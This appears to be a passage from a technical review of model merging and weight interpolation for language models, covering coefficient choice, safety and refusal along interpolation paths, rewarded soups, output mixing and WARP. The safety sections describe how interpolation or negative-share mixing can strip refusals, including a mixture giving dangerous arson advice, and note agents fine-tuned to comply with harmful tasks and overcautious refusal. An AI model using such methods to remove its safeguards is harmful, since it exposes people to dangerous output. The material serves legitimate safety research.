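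The best λ also depends on how difficult the problems are. Yang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, mixed a 7-billion-weight mathematics model with a thinking model of the same size. On the easy GSM8K problems, the mixture at λ = 0.5 scored 91.9% and the thinking model 89.6%. On the harder 2024 AIME, the same mixture scored 20.0% and the thinking model 43.3%.

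### Ways of choosing

A fixed default coefficient requires no tuning. Wortsman and colleagues recommended 0.5 for image classifiers, and Hu and colleagues report that 0.5 generalises well across their benchmarks. That holds for knowledge questions, but at 0.5 the three Gemma models lose between 29 and 35 points on IFEval and Llama loses 49. *Realistic Evaluation of Model Merging for Compositional Generalization* (2024), which compares methods for merging several fine-tuned models, also finds simple averaging a good choice when tuning is impossible. A default may not suit models unlike those it was tested on. For merging several models without validation data, *TIES-Merging* (2023) recommends leaving the merged change at full size, after a search on eleven task-specific models in which scaling it by 0.9, 1.0 or 1.1 worked equally well.

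The standard alternative is to use a validation set, labelled examples kept apart from the test set. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) describes the usual procedure of picking the scaling factor with the highest validation accuracy and reporting accuracy on the test set. Its experiments repeat the search for every training length and random seed, which requires labelled data and computation that many users lack.

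For an assistant, the validation set has to cover everything the developer wants to keep. One workable rule is to choose the mixture with the lowest ECE among those that lose no more than 3 points on IFEval. For Hu and colleagues' results, this rule gives λ = 0.9 for the 12B and 27B Gemma models and no mixing for the 4B model or Llama. Choosing by MMLU-Pro accuracy alone would give λ between 0.4 and 0.5 for all three Gemmas and make them much worse assistants.

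A proxy replaces the real task with something easier to score. Zheng and colleagues used a reward model as a proxy for human judgement, and the models chosen with it also did better with a different judge. A proxy can also mislead, as when a test with random characters led to a coefficient that made Qwen's poems worse.

Yang and colleagues choose λ separately for each question. In one version, a small model learns from examples which mixtures solve which questions, preferring the shorter response when two mixtures are equally accurate. Another version needs no training and raises λ when the instruct and thinking models both have low confidence in their answers or when their confidence differs.

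| Qwen3 4B, five mathematics tests | Average accuracy | Length compared with the thinking model |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct model | 78.4% | 38% |
| Fixed λ = 0.5 | 85.3% | 53% |
| Fixed λ = 0.7 | 89.9% | 73% |
| λ per question, no training | 90.7% | 60% |
| λ per question, trained | 91.6% | 71% |
| Thinking model | 88.2% | 100% |

Most of the accuracy gain comes from a good fixed λ. Choosing λ for each question adds 1 or 2 points, and the version without training also shortens the responses. Per-question selection needs a different set of weights for each λ, so serving many users at once would be harder than with a single mixture.

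### Choosing on the test questions

According to *Realistic Evaluation of Model Merging for Compositional Generalization*, earlier merging papers generally reported results for the best settings, which can hide how sensitive a method is to its settings. Choosing the settings on the test itself, as Hu and colleagues did, also inflates the result. If nine mixtures were equally good and their scores had independent chance errors with standard deviation σ, the highest score would be about 1.5σ too high on average, or about 3 points on IFEval and about 14 on a set of 30 competition problems.

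Neighbouring mixtures answer the same questions and share many mistakes, which makes the inflation smaller:

inflation ≈ 1.5σ · √(1 − ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the errors of two mixtures. With ρ = 0.8, the 3 points on IFEval shrink to about 1.3.

By this bound, selection could add at most about 0.7 points to Hu and colleagues' peak results on MMLU-Pro, well below the largest gains there, and about 2 points on GPQA, enough to account for every gain. Zhu and colleagues say they chose their scaling factors on the same 90 problems they report results on. Their accuracy rose by 29 and 49 points, far more than selection could add, but the exact scaling factor at which each peak occurs is uncertain.

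Choosing a coefficient by its test score matters less when it favours a competitor. *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging* (2026) reports the best result of every rival method over a range of coefficients, which makes it harder for its own method to lead. Its 11.9-point lead over the strongest method that merges weight by weight would hold under a different choice of coefficient, but the paper acknowledges that its lead of about 1 point over another method would not.

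## Harmful outputs and refusals along the path

Post-training also teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and avoid abusive language, and mixing could undo this along with the overconfidence. The Gemma-3 12B mixture at λ = 0.9 showed almost no drawbacks in instruction following and calibration, but it lost most of the improvement from post-training on a toxicity test.

### Toxicity and hazardous knowledge

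Hu and colleagues ran two safety tests on interpolated versions of Gemma-3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. ToxiGen consists of machine-written statements, many of them subtly hateful, and a higher score is safer. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons or attack computer systems, so a higher score means more hazardous knowledge.

| λ | ToxiGen, Gemma | ToxiGen, Qwen | WMDP, Gemma | WMDP, Qwen |
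|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (instruct) | 86.4 | 82.8 | 56.4 | 58.4 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 62.1 |
| 0.8 | 58.1 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 62.2 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 62.5 |
| 0.6 | 45.9 | 58.2 | 58.7 | 62.3 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.5 | 58.8 | 62.1 |
| 0.3 | 43.2 | 58.0 | 57.8 | 60.8 |
| 0 (base) | 43.2 | 60.3 | 56.2 | 60.8 |

Moving from the instruct model (λ = 1) to λ = 0.9 lowered Gemma's ToxiGen score by 28 points, about two thirds of what post-training had added. Qwen's score fell 25 points, to below that of its base model. Hu and colleagues conclude that toxicity increases towards the base model. This is true of the endpoints, but nearly all of Qwen's change happens between λ = 0.9 and λ = 1.

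Calibration and instruction following showed similar jumps in some models, and part of this drop may also come from a difference in prompting.

ToxiGen also probably did not measure toxic writing here. Hu and colleagues describe it as a test of generative toxicity, but they ran their evaluations with the LM Evaluation Harness, a standard toolkit whose usual version of ToxiGen asks the model whether a statement is hateful. If they used that version, the score measures how accurately the model recognises hateful statements. Gemma's scores fit this reading, staying at 43.2 or 43.3 from the base model to λ = 0.5, as they would if the model gave almost every statement the same answer.

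The WMDP scores changed much less. Hu and colleagues call them stable, although the highest-scoring mixtures exceeded both parents, by 2.4 points for Gemma and 1.7 for Qwen. Mixtures of the same models also beat both parents on MMLU-Pro, so the WMDP increase probably comes from the same general improvement in answering knowledge questions. A developer who chooses λ for its knowledge scores may therefore also get a model with slightly more hazardous knowledge.

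Neither test asks a model to do something harmful and checks whether it refuses.

### The base model as a safety floor

Hu and colleagues call the public base model a "Safety Floor". They argue that a mixture adds no new risk because anyone can already download the base model, and that any mixture is inherently at least as safe as the base model alone.

Their table does not quite support this. All nine Qwen mixtures scored 1.0 to 2.5 points lower than the base model on ToxiGen, and every Gemma mixture scored higher than the base model on WMDP. The differences are small, and some may be due to chance. But averaging weights does not guarantee that a mixture's behaviour will lie between its parents'. For example, some mixtures answer more questions correctly than both parents.

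A base model often doesn't carry out requests, so it is also a poor assistant for someone with harmful aims. A mixture might follow instructions well enough to be useful while refusing less often than the instruct model. It would then help more with harmful requests than either parent. Neither ToxiGen nor WMDP would detect this.

The floor argument is about what publishing a mixture adds to the world. For a company that replaces its assistant with a mixture, the relevant comparison is with the instruct model, because users expect the new assistant to be as safe as the old one. On ToxiGen, both mixtures at λ = 0.9 did far worse than the instruct model. Hu and colleagues warn that any promising mixture needs rigorous safety testing before anyone deploys it.

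### Refusal along a straight line

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, measured refusal in models interpolated between the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B. They gave each model 80 requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions, and recorded the *attack success rate*, the share of requests that the model did not refuse. They ran the test with and without the chat template to separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the weights.

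The chat model refused far more often than the base model with either format. With the chat template, mixtures close to the chat model were as safe as the chat model. This surprised Peng and colleagues, who knew that a little further fine-tuning can destroy a model's refusals, which suggested that small changes to the chat model's weights might make it much less safe.

Mixing outputs would produce a flat region of this kind. Suppose that the base model refuses a harmful request 1% of the time and the chat model 99%, and treat refusing or complying as a single choice. The weighted average of the models' scores then gives

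log-odds of refusal at λ = (1 − λ) · log(0.01/0.99) + λ · log(0.99/0.01)

| λ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1% | 6% | 28.5% | 50% | 71.5% | 94% | 99% |

The refusal rate falls by 5 points as λ goes from 1 to 0.8, and by 43 points as it goes from 0.6 to 0.4. Peng and colleagues also had every model always choose its most probable token, so each request has a yes-or-no outcome, which makes the change sharper. If most requests switch at about the same λ, a developer who tests only a few mixtures could see no loss at one value and a large loss at the next.

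Peng and colleagues moved the weights of four chat models in random directions and found what they call a *safety basin*. Within a certain distance of the original weights, the models stayed about as safe as before, but beyond it their safety dropped abruptly. Scores on tests of mathematics, history and policy instead declined gradually with distance.

*AsFT* (2025) turns this into a definition. If S is the attack success rate, θ the aligned weights and d₁ and d₂ two random directions, the basin is the set of moves (a, b) within fixed limits for which

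S(θ + a · d₁ + b · d₂) ≤ threshold

The definition covers only random directions, but the step towards the base model reverses the training that produced the refusals. In a space of billions of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to that step, so a wide basin in random directions is weak evidence of how far a user can safely interpolate. The Llama 2 interpolation line is more relevant evidence, but it covers only one pair of models.

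A model's refusal rate is an incomplete guide to how safe it stays when its weights change. The Llama 3, Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna chat models all complied with at most 2.5% of 520 harmful requests, but they differed in safety after Peng and colleagues perturbed their weights. The researchers' VISAGE score averages the safety margin over many perturbed copies of a model, and Llama 3 scored highest and Vicuna lowest. Two assistants that look equally safe may therefore stop refusing at different points along the path.

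The measurement is less reliable near the base model. Peng and colleagues detected refusals by searching responses for typical refusal phrases. When given the chat template, the base model sometimes repeated the template's safety instructions, and the detector counted this as a refusal. The detector could also make the opposite error and count an attack as successful when the base model answers a harmful request with irrelevant text.

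### Restoring refusals after later fine-tuning

Interpolation can also make a model safer. Developers often fine-tune an aligned assistant on a particular task, such as answering medical questions, and this can weaken its refusals even when the training data contain nothing harmful. If the aligned assistant is λ = 0 and the task-tuned version is λ = 1, moving back toward λ = 0 restores the effects of safety training.

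Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, fine-tuned three models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights on four tasks, then averaged each fine-tuned model's weights with those of the original aligned model. They measured harmful responses to requests from AdvBench and HEx-PHI. The merged models kept much more of the original models' safety than the fine-tuned ones did, and task scores mostly stayed the same or improved. The method needs no safety data, which matters because companies rarely publish the data they used for alignment.

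Farn and colleagues chose λ using validation examples from the task, which partly explains the good task scores. The safety gain was a by-product of that choice, and a smaller λ would probably have led to more refusals and somewhat lower task scores.

The log-odds formula shows why averaging can recover most of the lost refusals while undoing only half of the weight change. If the aligned model refuses a harmful request 99% of the time and the fine-tuned model 40%, their equal mixture refuses 89% of the time, recovering five sixths of the lost refusals.

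This works only if later fine-tuning leaves the ability to refuse in place, and *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) provides evidence that it does. In Llama-3.1 8B fine-tuned on 100 ordinary instruction examples, starting each response with a fixed apology such as "I'm sorry" reduced the attack success rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in one setting and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. The apology contains no information about safety, so the model must still have had much of what it needed to refuse.

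In the same experiments, training on 10 safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% after the 100-example fine-tune, and 50 examples were enough after a fine-tune on 5,000, with little loss of general ability. Someone who can run a short training job may therefore not need to merge models, though averaging remains useful when both checkpoints are available but safety data is not.

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, compared merging with methods that protect safety during the later fine-tuning. They used models with 2 and 7 billion weights from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral families and three tasks: school mathematics, judging the sentiment of reviews, and coding. Their merging method, MagMax, compares how far each weight had moved from the base model after safety training and after the later task, and keeps the larger movement instead of averaging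 the two.

Suppose safety training moved a weight by +0.04 and the later task pulled it back to +0.01. MagMax keeps +0.04, while an equal average gives +0.025. If the task instead moved the weight further, to +0.06, MagMax keeps +0.06 and the aligned value has no influence on the result.

MagMax left models safer than ordinary fine-tuning did, but less safe than methods that replay safety examples did, and the models lost some coding skill. The best method overall, *dark experience replay*, stores harmful prompts with the aligned model's raw scores for its refusals, and trains the model to reproduce those scores while it learns the new task. The replayed data cover the refusals that fine-tuning can weaken, but probably only the company that aligned the model has that data.

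### Changing fewer weights

Averaging every layer undoes some task learning even in layers where fine-tuning did not harm safety. *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera et al., 2025) merges only the layers whose fine-tuned changes depart from a set of directions associated with safety. In tests on Llama 2 7B chat and Qwen2 7B instruct, fine-tuned on school mathematics and medical questions, this method consistently produced fewer harmful outputs than the other defences without a significant loss of task skill. A later version reports the same pattern on four models and two sets of harmful requests.

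Unlike plain averaging, *SafeMERGE* requires merging with a separate model fine-tuned on safety data. A small public dataset is enough for that fine-tuning, and the same model can serve for many tasks.

*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) introduces SPECTRA, a method that finds a direction in the aligned model's activations that tracks refusal and writes it into the fine-tuned model's weights with a formula instead of training. The paper reports large safety gains across several fine-tuned models, which kept their specialist skills. It also gives evidence that models fine-tuned from the same assistant share this direction.

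Targeted repairs assume that safety depends on a separate part of the weights. *SafeTune* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing such repairs, cites work that found that safety and capability updates are not linearly separable. A repair confined to a few directions could therefore miss some of the damage to safety or remove some capabilities, so the assumption should be tested for each model.

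### What the safety tests leave out

AdvBench and HEx-PHI contain only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. *SLIM* (2026) shows how to correct for this when comparing merged models. It combines the refusal rate on harmful prompts, R_h, with the rate on benign prompts, R_b:

balanced score = (R_h + 100 − R_b) / 2

A model that refuses everything scores 50, as does one that refuses nothing. Equally averaging the weights of an overcautious assistant and its task-tuned version might restore unnecessary refusals along with the useful ones, and this would look like an improvement on a test with only harmful prompts. Tests of harmful requests can also give conflicting results for the same model, so *SafeTune* recommends using several.

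Farn and colleagues tested only models fine-tuned on harmless data and used no prompts designed to get around refusals. *SafeMERGE* also focused on harmless tasks. These results may not hold when a customer's training data include harmful examples, because the fine-tuned model may have learned to comply with harmful requests, not just become less likely to refuse them.

Chat tests are even less informative about agents, which are models that act through tools such as a web browser or a file system. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) cites several studies in which agents complied with harmful requests that the same models would refuse in a chat. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, found that fine-tuning aligned models for agent tasks made them more likely to carry out harmful tasks and less likely to refuse them. Averaging their weights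 with the aligned model's might repair this damage, but Hahm, Min and colleagues instead began the agent's responses with automatically generated text that steers it towards refusing harmful requests.

An agent can also do harm while carrying out a legitimate request, such as by deleting files that its user needs. Refusal rates don't measure this. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which one language model simulates the tools and another scores the agent separately for safety and helpfulness. The researchers had expected later training for helpfulness to destroy the agents' safety, as often happens in chat, but their results suggest that safety training can survive it. Measuring both scores at each value of λ would show whether a mixture acts as carefully as the assistant it replaces.

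## Averaging models tuned for different rewards

Interpolating towards the starting model weakens everything that tuning added, including changes the developer wanted to keep at full strength. To adjust traits separately, the developer needs a model tuned for each. They can tune one model to be helpful and another to be harmless, then average their weights in whatever proportion suits the user. Researchers call such an average a *soup*.

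### One tuning run per reward

Ramé, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed a recipe with three steps.

1. Start from one pre-trained model and tune a separate copy for each reward. For summaries, one reward might measure completeness and another factual accuracy.
2. Average the tuned weights, giving each model a share.
3. Try several sets of shares on validation examples and keep the soup that best fits the user's preferences.

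With N rewards, the soup's weights are

θ = w₁ · θ₁ + w₂ · θ₂ + … + w_N · θ_N

where no share w is negative and the shares add up to 1. They stand for how much the user cares about each reward.

The usual alternative, *multi-objective reinforcement learning* (MORL), averages the rewards instead of the weights. The developer chooses the shares first and tunes a model on the combined reward w₁ · r₁ + w₂ · r₂ + …, so every new preference needs another training run. If the shares move in steps of 0.1, the number of runs grows quickly:

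| Rewards | Runs with MORL | Runs with a soup |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 2 |
| 3 | 66 | 3 |
| 4 | 286 | 4 |

A soup can replace all these runs only if two assumptions hold. First, a soup must score at least as well on each reward as the weighted average of its ingredients' scores. If one model scores 4 for completeness and the other scores 2, a soup that weights them equally must score at least 3. Second, the soups must form the Pareto front, meaning that no model from the same training procedure beats them on every reward. Ramé and colleagues call these working hypotheses. They prove that both approximately hold in a simplified case where the weights stay close together, and rely on experiments for other cases.

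As with other weight averages, the runs must share a pre-trained starting point, so a developer cannot make a soup from two unrelated models.

### Text, images and simulated walking

For text, Ramé and colleagues used PPO to tune an instruction-tuned LLaMA 7B. The tasks were summarising news and Reddit posts, answering technical questions, writing film reviews and acting as an assistant. In each task, the soups scored above the straight line between the two specialists' rewards, and their front passed through the result of a MORL run that weighted the two rewards equally.

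They compared soups with MORL on other kinds of model too.

| Task | Rewards | Soups compared with MORL |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Completeness and factual accuracy | Slightly worse |
| Reddit summaries | Completeness and factual accuracy | About equal |
| Image captions | Two measures of overlap with human captions | Equal |
| Image generation | Two models of aesthetic taste | Better |
| Walking by a simulated humanoid | Speed, with and without a penalty on large actions | Slightly worse |

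The summary results use the area between each front and an ideal point, so lower is better. On news, the area was 0.367 for soups and 0.340 for MORL. On Reddit, it was 1.176 for soups and 1.186 for MORL. Each area depends on a few points on the front, so these small differences matter less than the reduction in training runs.

In image generation, a soup containing 10 or 20% of the second model beat the first model even on the reward the first model was tuned for. Soups were less useful for finding objects in pictures. Tuning for small objects made the model worse at large ones. An equal average of three models, tuned for small, medium and large objects, only matched the starting model, apparently because the gains and losses cancelled out.

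The text experiments may also have been an easy test. Outside summarisation, the reward models all measured whether an answer was adequate and differed mainly in how their developers had built them, which left little to trade off. The evaluation used automatic reward models rather than human readers, so a soup could score well by exploiting their flaws.

### How a soup relates to its starting model

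Let θ₀ be the starting model and δ₁ = θ₁ − θ₀ the change that the first run made to it. Because the shares add up to 1, the soup is

θ = θ₀ + w₁ · δ₁ + w₂ · δ₂ + …

Adding the starting model as one more ingredient, with a share of 1 − λ, gives

θ = θ₀ + λ · (w₁ · δ₁ + w₂ · δ₂ + …)

Changing the shares w alters the balance between the rewards, while lowering λ shrinks all the fine-tuning changes by the same factor. For example, at λ = 0.8, an equal average of a summariser tuned for completeness and one tuned for accuracy becomes 40% of each tuned model and 20% starting model.

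The two operations are less separate than the formulas suggest, because averaging also shortens the tuning. Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, tuned copies of the Gemma 7B model for the same reward, changing only the order of the prompts. The changes from different runs were almost at right angles to each other. If two changes have the same length l and the angle between them is Ω, their average has length

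l · √(1 − 2(1 − cos Ω)(w − w²))

where w is the share of the second model. At right angles and equal shares this is 0.71 · l, and with four such models the length falls to half. A soup therefore sits closer to the starting model than its ingredients do, and it contains only half of each change when it has two equal ingredients. Part of its good trade-off may come from this partial return to the starting model, which a comparison of reward fronts cannot separate from the benefit of combining skills.

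### Controlling style

The shares are useful as controls only if the model's behaviour changes predictably with them. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Continuous Language Model Interpolation Yields Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation*, tested this on five attributes of writing: simplicity, formality, politeness, sentiment and humour. In their 2024 preprint, they used LoRA to tune two copies of Llama 2 7B for each attribute, one at each extreme. For simplicity, one copy learned from very simple stories and the other from chapters of novels. They then combined all ten models:

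θ = θ₀ + Σ w_i · [a_i · δ₊ᵢ + (1 − a_i) · δ₋ᵢ]

Here δ₊ᵢ and δ₋ᵢ are the changes that lead to the two extremes of attribute i. The number a_i sets the position between the extremes, and w_i sets how much that attribute counts in the mixture.

The models generated three continuations for each of 1,000 story prompts, and a classifier scored each attribute. With a single attribute, the score rose smoothly as a went from 0 to 1. The rise was nearly linear for politeness, formality and simplicity, but levelled off near the extremes for sentiment and humour. The mixtures predicted Wikipedia text at least as well as the worse of the two tuned models.

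With extrapolation, scores continued to change predictably until a reached about −1 or 2. Beyond that range, the text deteriorated and the scores became erratic.

When several attributes were combined, changing one usually had little effect on the others. Exceptions included mixtures of humour, formality and simplicity, where a model tuned for one style also scored high on another. The weight changes for politeness and humour were also further from being at right angles than most pairs were. A user who asks for one of these styles may therefore also get some of another.

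Because the shares w_i add up to 1, controlling five attributes equally gives each only a fifth of its full change. Consistent with this, Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis found that a_i had a larger effect when its attribute had a larger share. Control is therefore predictable, but it is weak when a user wants several strong styles at once. They tested one 7-billion-weight model, and classifiers rather than readers judged the style.

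### Mixing outputs instead of weights

In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that averaging weights can miss the best trade-off between rewards. Their alternative, *multi-objective decoding* (MOD), extends decoding-time realignment to several tuned models. It averages the models' logits, weighted by the user's share for each reward, and picks the most probable next token.

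The ideal formula for preference training gives a reason to mix outputs. If each specialist is the ideal solution for its own reward, then

π₁^(w₁) · π₂^(w₂) ∝ π₀ · exp(β · (w₁ · r₁ + w₂ · r₂))

which is the ideal solution for the combined reward. Suppose that the starting model gives three summaries equal probability and β = 5.

| Summary | Completeness reward | Accuracy reward | Model tuned for completeness | Model tuned for accuracy | Mixture, equal shares |
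|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 81% | 1% | 21% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1% | 81% | 21% |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 18% | 18% | 58% |

Summary C is the best compromise, and the mixture gives it the highest probability although neither specialist does. Averaging the two models' probabilities would leave C at 18%.

A soup approximates this mixture only when the logits change in proportion to the weights. Shi and colleagues prove that, with the usual KL penalty, there are networks and rewards for which no soup reaches the best trade-off. Even when a suitable soup exists, its shares need not match the user's preferences. To show how averaging can fail, they use an attention layer, which multiplies two sets of weights, the queries and the keys. Flipping the sign of both leaves the product unchanged, since 2 × 3 and (−2) × (−3) both equal 6. But averaging the two versions gives 0 × 0, and the layer stops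 working.

This proves that soups have no general guarantee, but not that they usually fail. If two runs start from the same model, it is very unlikely that only one of them will flip the signs of a whole layer. Experiments are needed to measure how much a soup loses in practice.

Shi and colleagues tuned Llama 2 7B with PPO and compared MOD, soups and MORL. On Reddit summaries, MOD generally had the best front. For a chat assistant rewarded for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, MOD clearly beat soups on every pair of rewards, but MORL balanced harmlessness and humour better than MOD. When all three rewards had equal shares, MOD's overall reward was 12.8% higher than the soup's. That percentage is hard to interpret because reward scores have no natural zero, so the fronts are better evidence.

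Ramé and colleagues had found the same ranking in image captioning, where averaging the models' predictions beat averaging their weights. They object to averaging predictions because the computation grows with each model in the mixture. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that MOD needs more memory. They reduce the extra memory by storing the specialists as small LoRA adapters on one shared model, but each specialist still has to process the text. MOD suits a developer who wants the best trade-off and has the computing resources, or who wants to explore preferences before committing to a training run.

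MOD also works with models of different sizes, provided they share a token vocabulary. Shi and colleagues combined a 7-billion-weight coding model with two 13-billion-weight chat models, which weight averaging cannot do. With shares of 0.75, 0.10 and 0.15, the combination solved 45.1% of coding problems and 44% of school mathematics problems, compared with 41.7% and 33% for the coding model alone. This made it a better all-round model, but the chat models on their own solved more of the mathematics problems, at 45.5% and 49.5%.

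Neither a soup nor MOD can find a compromise if tuning has erased the information about it. Shi and colleagues give an example with four possible answers. Answer A is best for one reward and worst for the other, and B is the reverse. One of the remaining two, C or D, scores moderately well on both. Without a KL penalty to hold the models near their starting point, one specialist always answers A and the other always answers B, so their outputs don't show whether C or D is the good compromise. The penalty keeps some probability on every answer, and those small probabilities reflect how good each answer is.

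The shares can also be negative, which creates a safety problem. Shi and colleagues mixed a model tuned for better answers with one tuned for safer answers, giving the safer model a share of −4 and the other a share of 5. The harmlessness score fell from −8.3 to −14.9, and the mixture gave fluent, dangerous advice about arson. The soup with the same shares only repeated one word. A model tuned for a reward can thus also be used to pursue the opposite, so anyone with the weights of a safety-tuned model and a comparable one could steer away from safety without training an unsafe model.

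### One model that takes preferences as input

A developer can also train a single *steerable* model that takes the user's preferences, such as 70% helpfulness and 30% humour, in its prompt. The user can then change the preferences with each request. According to Shi and colleagues, training such a model still requires reward models, and it is uncertain how well it generalises to preferences unlike those it was trained on.

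Soups don't need the special prompts, and a developer can add a reward with one more tuning run instead of retraining the whole model. But each preference needs its own averaged copy of the weights, as each value of λ does when λ is chosen for each question.

### Several runs towards one goal

Rewarded soups took their name from *model soups*, which Wortsman and other researchers introduced in 2022. A model soup averages models tuned for the same task with different training settings, such as learning rates. It is meant to produce one better model, rather than a range of models with different trade-offs between rewards.

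WARP (weight averaged rewarded policies) applies this idea to preference training, then moves the result partway back towards the starting model. It has three stages.

1. Tune two or more copies of an SFT model for the same reward. The KL penalty measures distance from a moving average of the copy's own weights instead of the SFT model, so the penalty gradually loosens.
2. Merge the copies with SLERP.
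3. Interpolate between the merged model and the starting model.

SLERP and linear averaging give nearly the same result for a model and its own tuned version, but they differ here because WARP applies SLERP to the changes δ₁ and δ₂ instead of the full weights. When these changes are at right angles, an equal linear average keeps 0.5 of each, while SLERP keeps 0.71 of each and preserves the length of the change. The linear average is therefore the SLERP merge moved 29% of the way back to the starting model. This fits the experiments, where SLERP gave higher reward and linear averaging stayed closer to the starting model.

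The last stage uses the interpolation formula to move the weights back towards their starting point. Ramé and colleagues found that this reduced the KL distance by a larger proportion than it reduced the reward. For small changes this is expected, because reward grows roughly in proportion to λ but KL grows with its square. At λ = 0.5, the model would therefore keep about half the added reward with a quarter of the KL distance. The resulting fronts of reward against KL were better than those of the individual training runs, and merging up to five copies improved them further.

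WARP can then repeat all three stages, using the model at λ = 0.3 as the next starting point. In side-by-side comparisons with Mixtral 8x7B, a larger open model, a single run with the moving-average penalty had a preference score of 0.07, where zero means equal preference. One round of WARP scored 0.13 and three rounds scored 0.18, but further rounds did not help. Three rounds took about 46,000 training steps, compared with 9,000 for the single run, so some of the gain may come from extra training.

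WARP's third round also beat an earlier release of Gemma 7B on six benchmarks, including GSM8K (66.8% against 55.6%). The two models differ in more than merging, so this result is weaker evidence about averaging than the comparison with a single run. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averaged reward models instead of language models, to make it harder for a language model to exploit one reward model's mistakes.

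Fu and colleagues varied the data instead of the settings. They trained four copies of Llama 2 7B, each on a separate random quarter of about 326,000 instruction examples, and averaged the resulting models. They compared this with a model soup of copies trained on all the data with different settings.

| Test | Base | Ordinary SFT | Model soup | Average of four quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 13.6 | 18.5 | 19.0 | 20.6 |
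| MMLU (knowledge) | 46.0 | 49.7 | 50.2 | 50.4 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 39.4 | 42.8 | 42.9 | 44.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.2 | 17.7 | 14.0 | 18.3 |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 24.9 | 25.8 | 26.0 | 29.1 |

Averaging the four quarters beat ordinary SFT and the model soup on all nine knowledge and reasoning tests. Several margins are small, and the gain over ordinary SFT on HumanEval is a single problem, but gains this consistent are unlikely to be due to chance. Averaging the quarters also beat ordinary SFT on both instruction-following tests and the model soup on one of them.

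Ordinary SFT also beat the base model on every test here, even after the late decline that Fu and colleagues set out to reduce. Neither filtering out low-quality examples nor replaying pre-training text removed the decline. Late in training, the loss on the training data fell nearly 20 times as much as the loss on held-out data, which suggests that the model was mostly learning quirks of its training examples.

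The models' errors fit the idea that averaging shrinks quirks the copies don't share. The four models shared about half of their combined errors on MMLU, and the averaged model usually answered correctly when only one of them was wrong. However, each copy trained on only a quarter of the data, and averaging weight changes that point in different directions makes the overall change smaller. The benefit may therefore come partly from tuning less, as it does when a developer interpolates back towards the base model.
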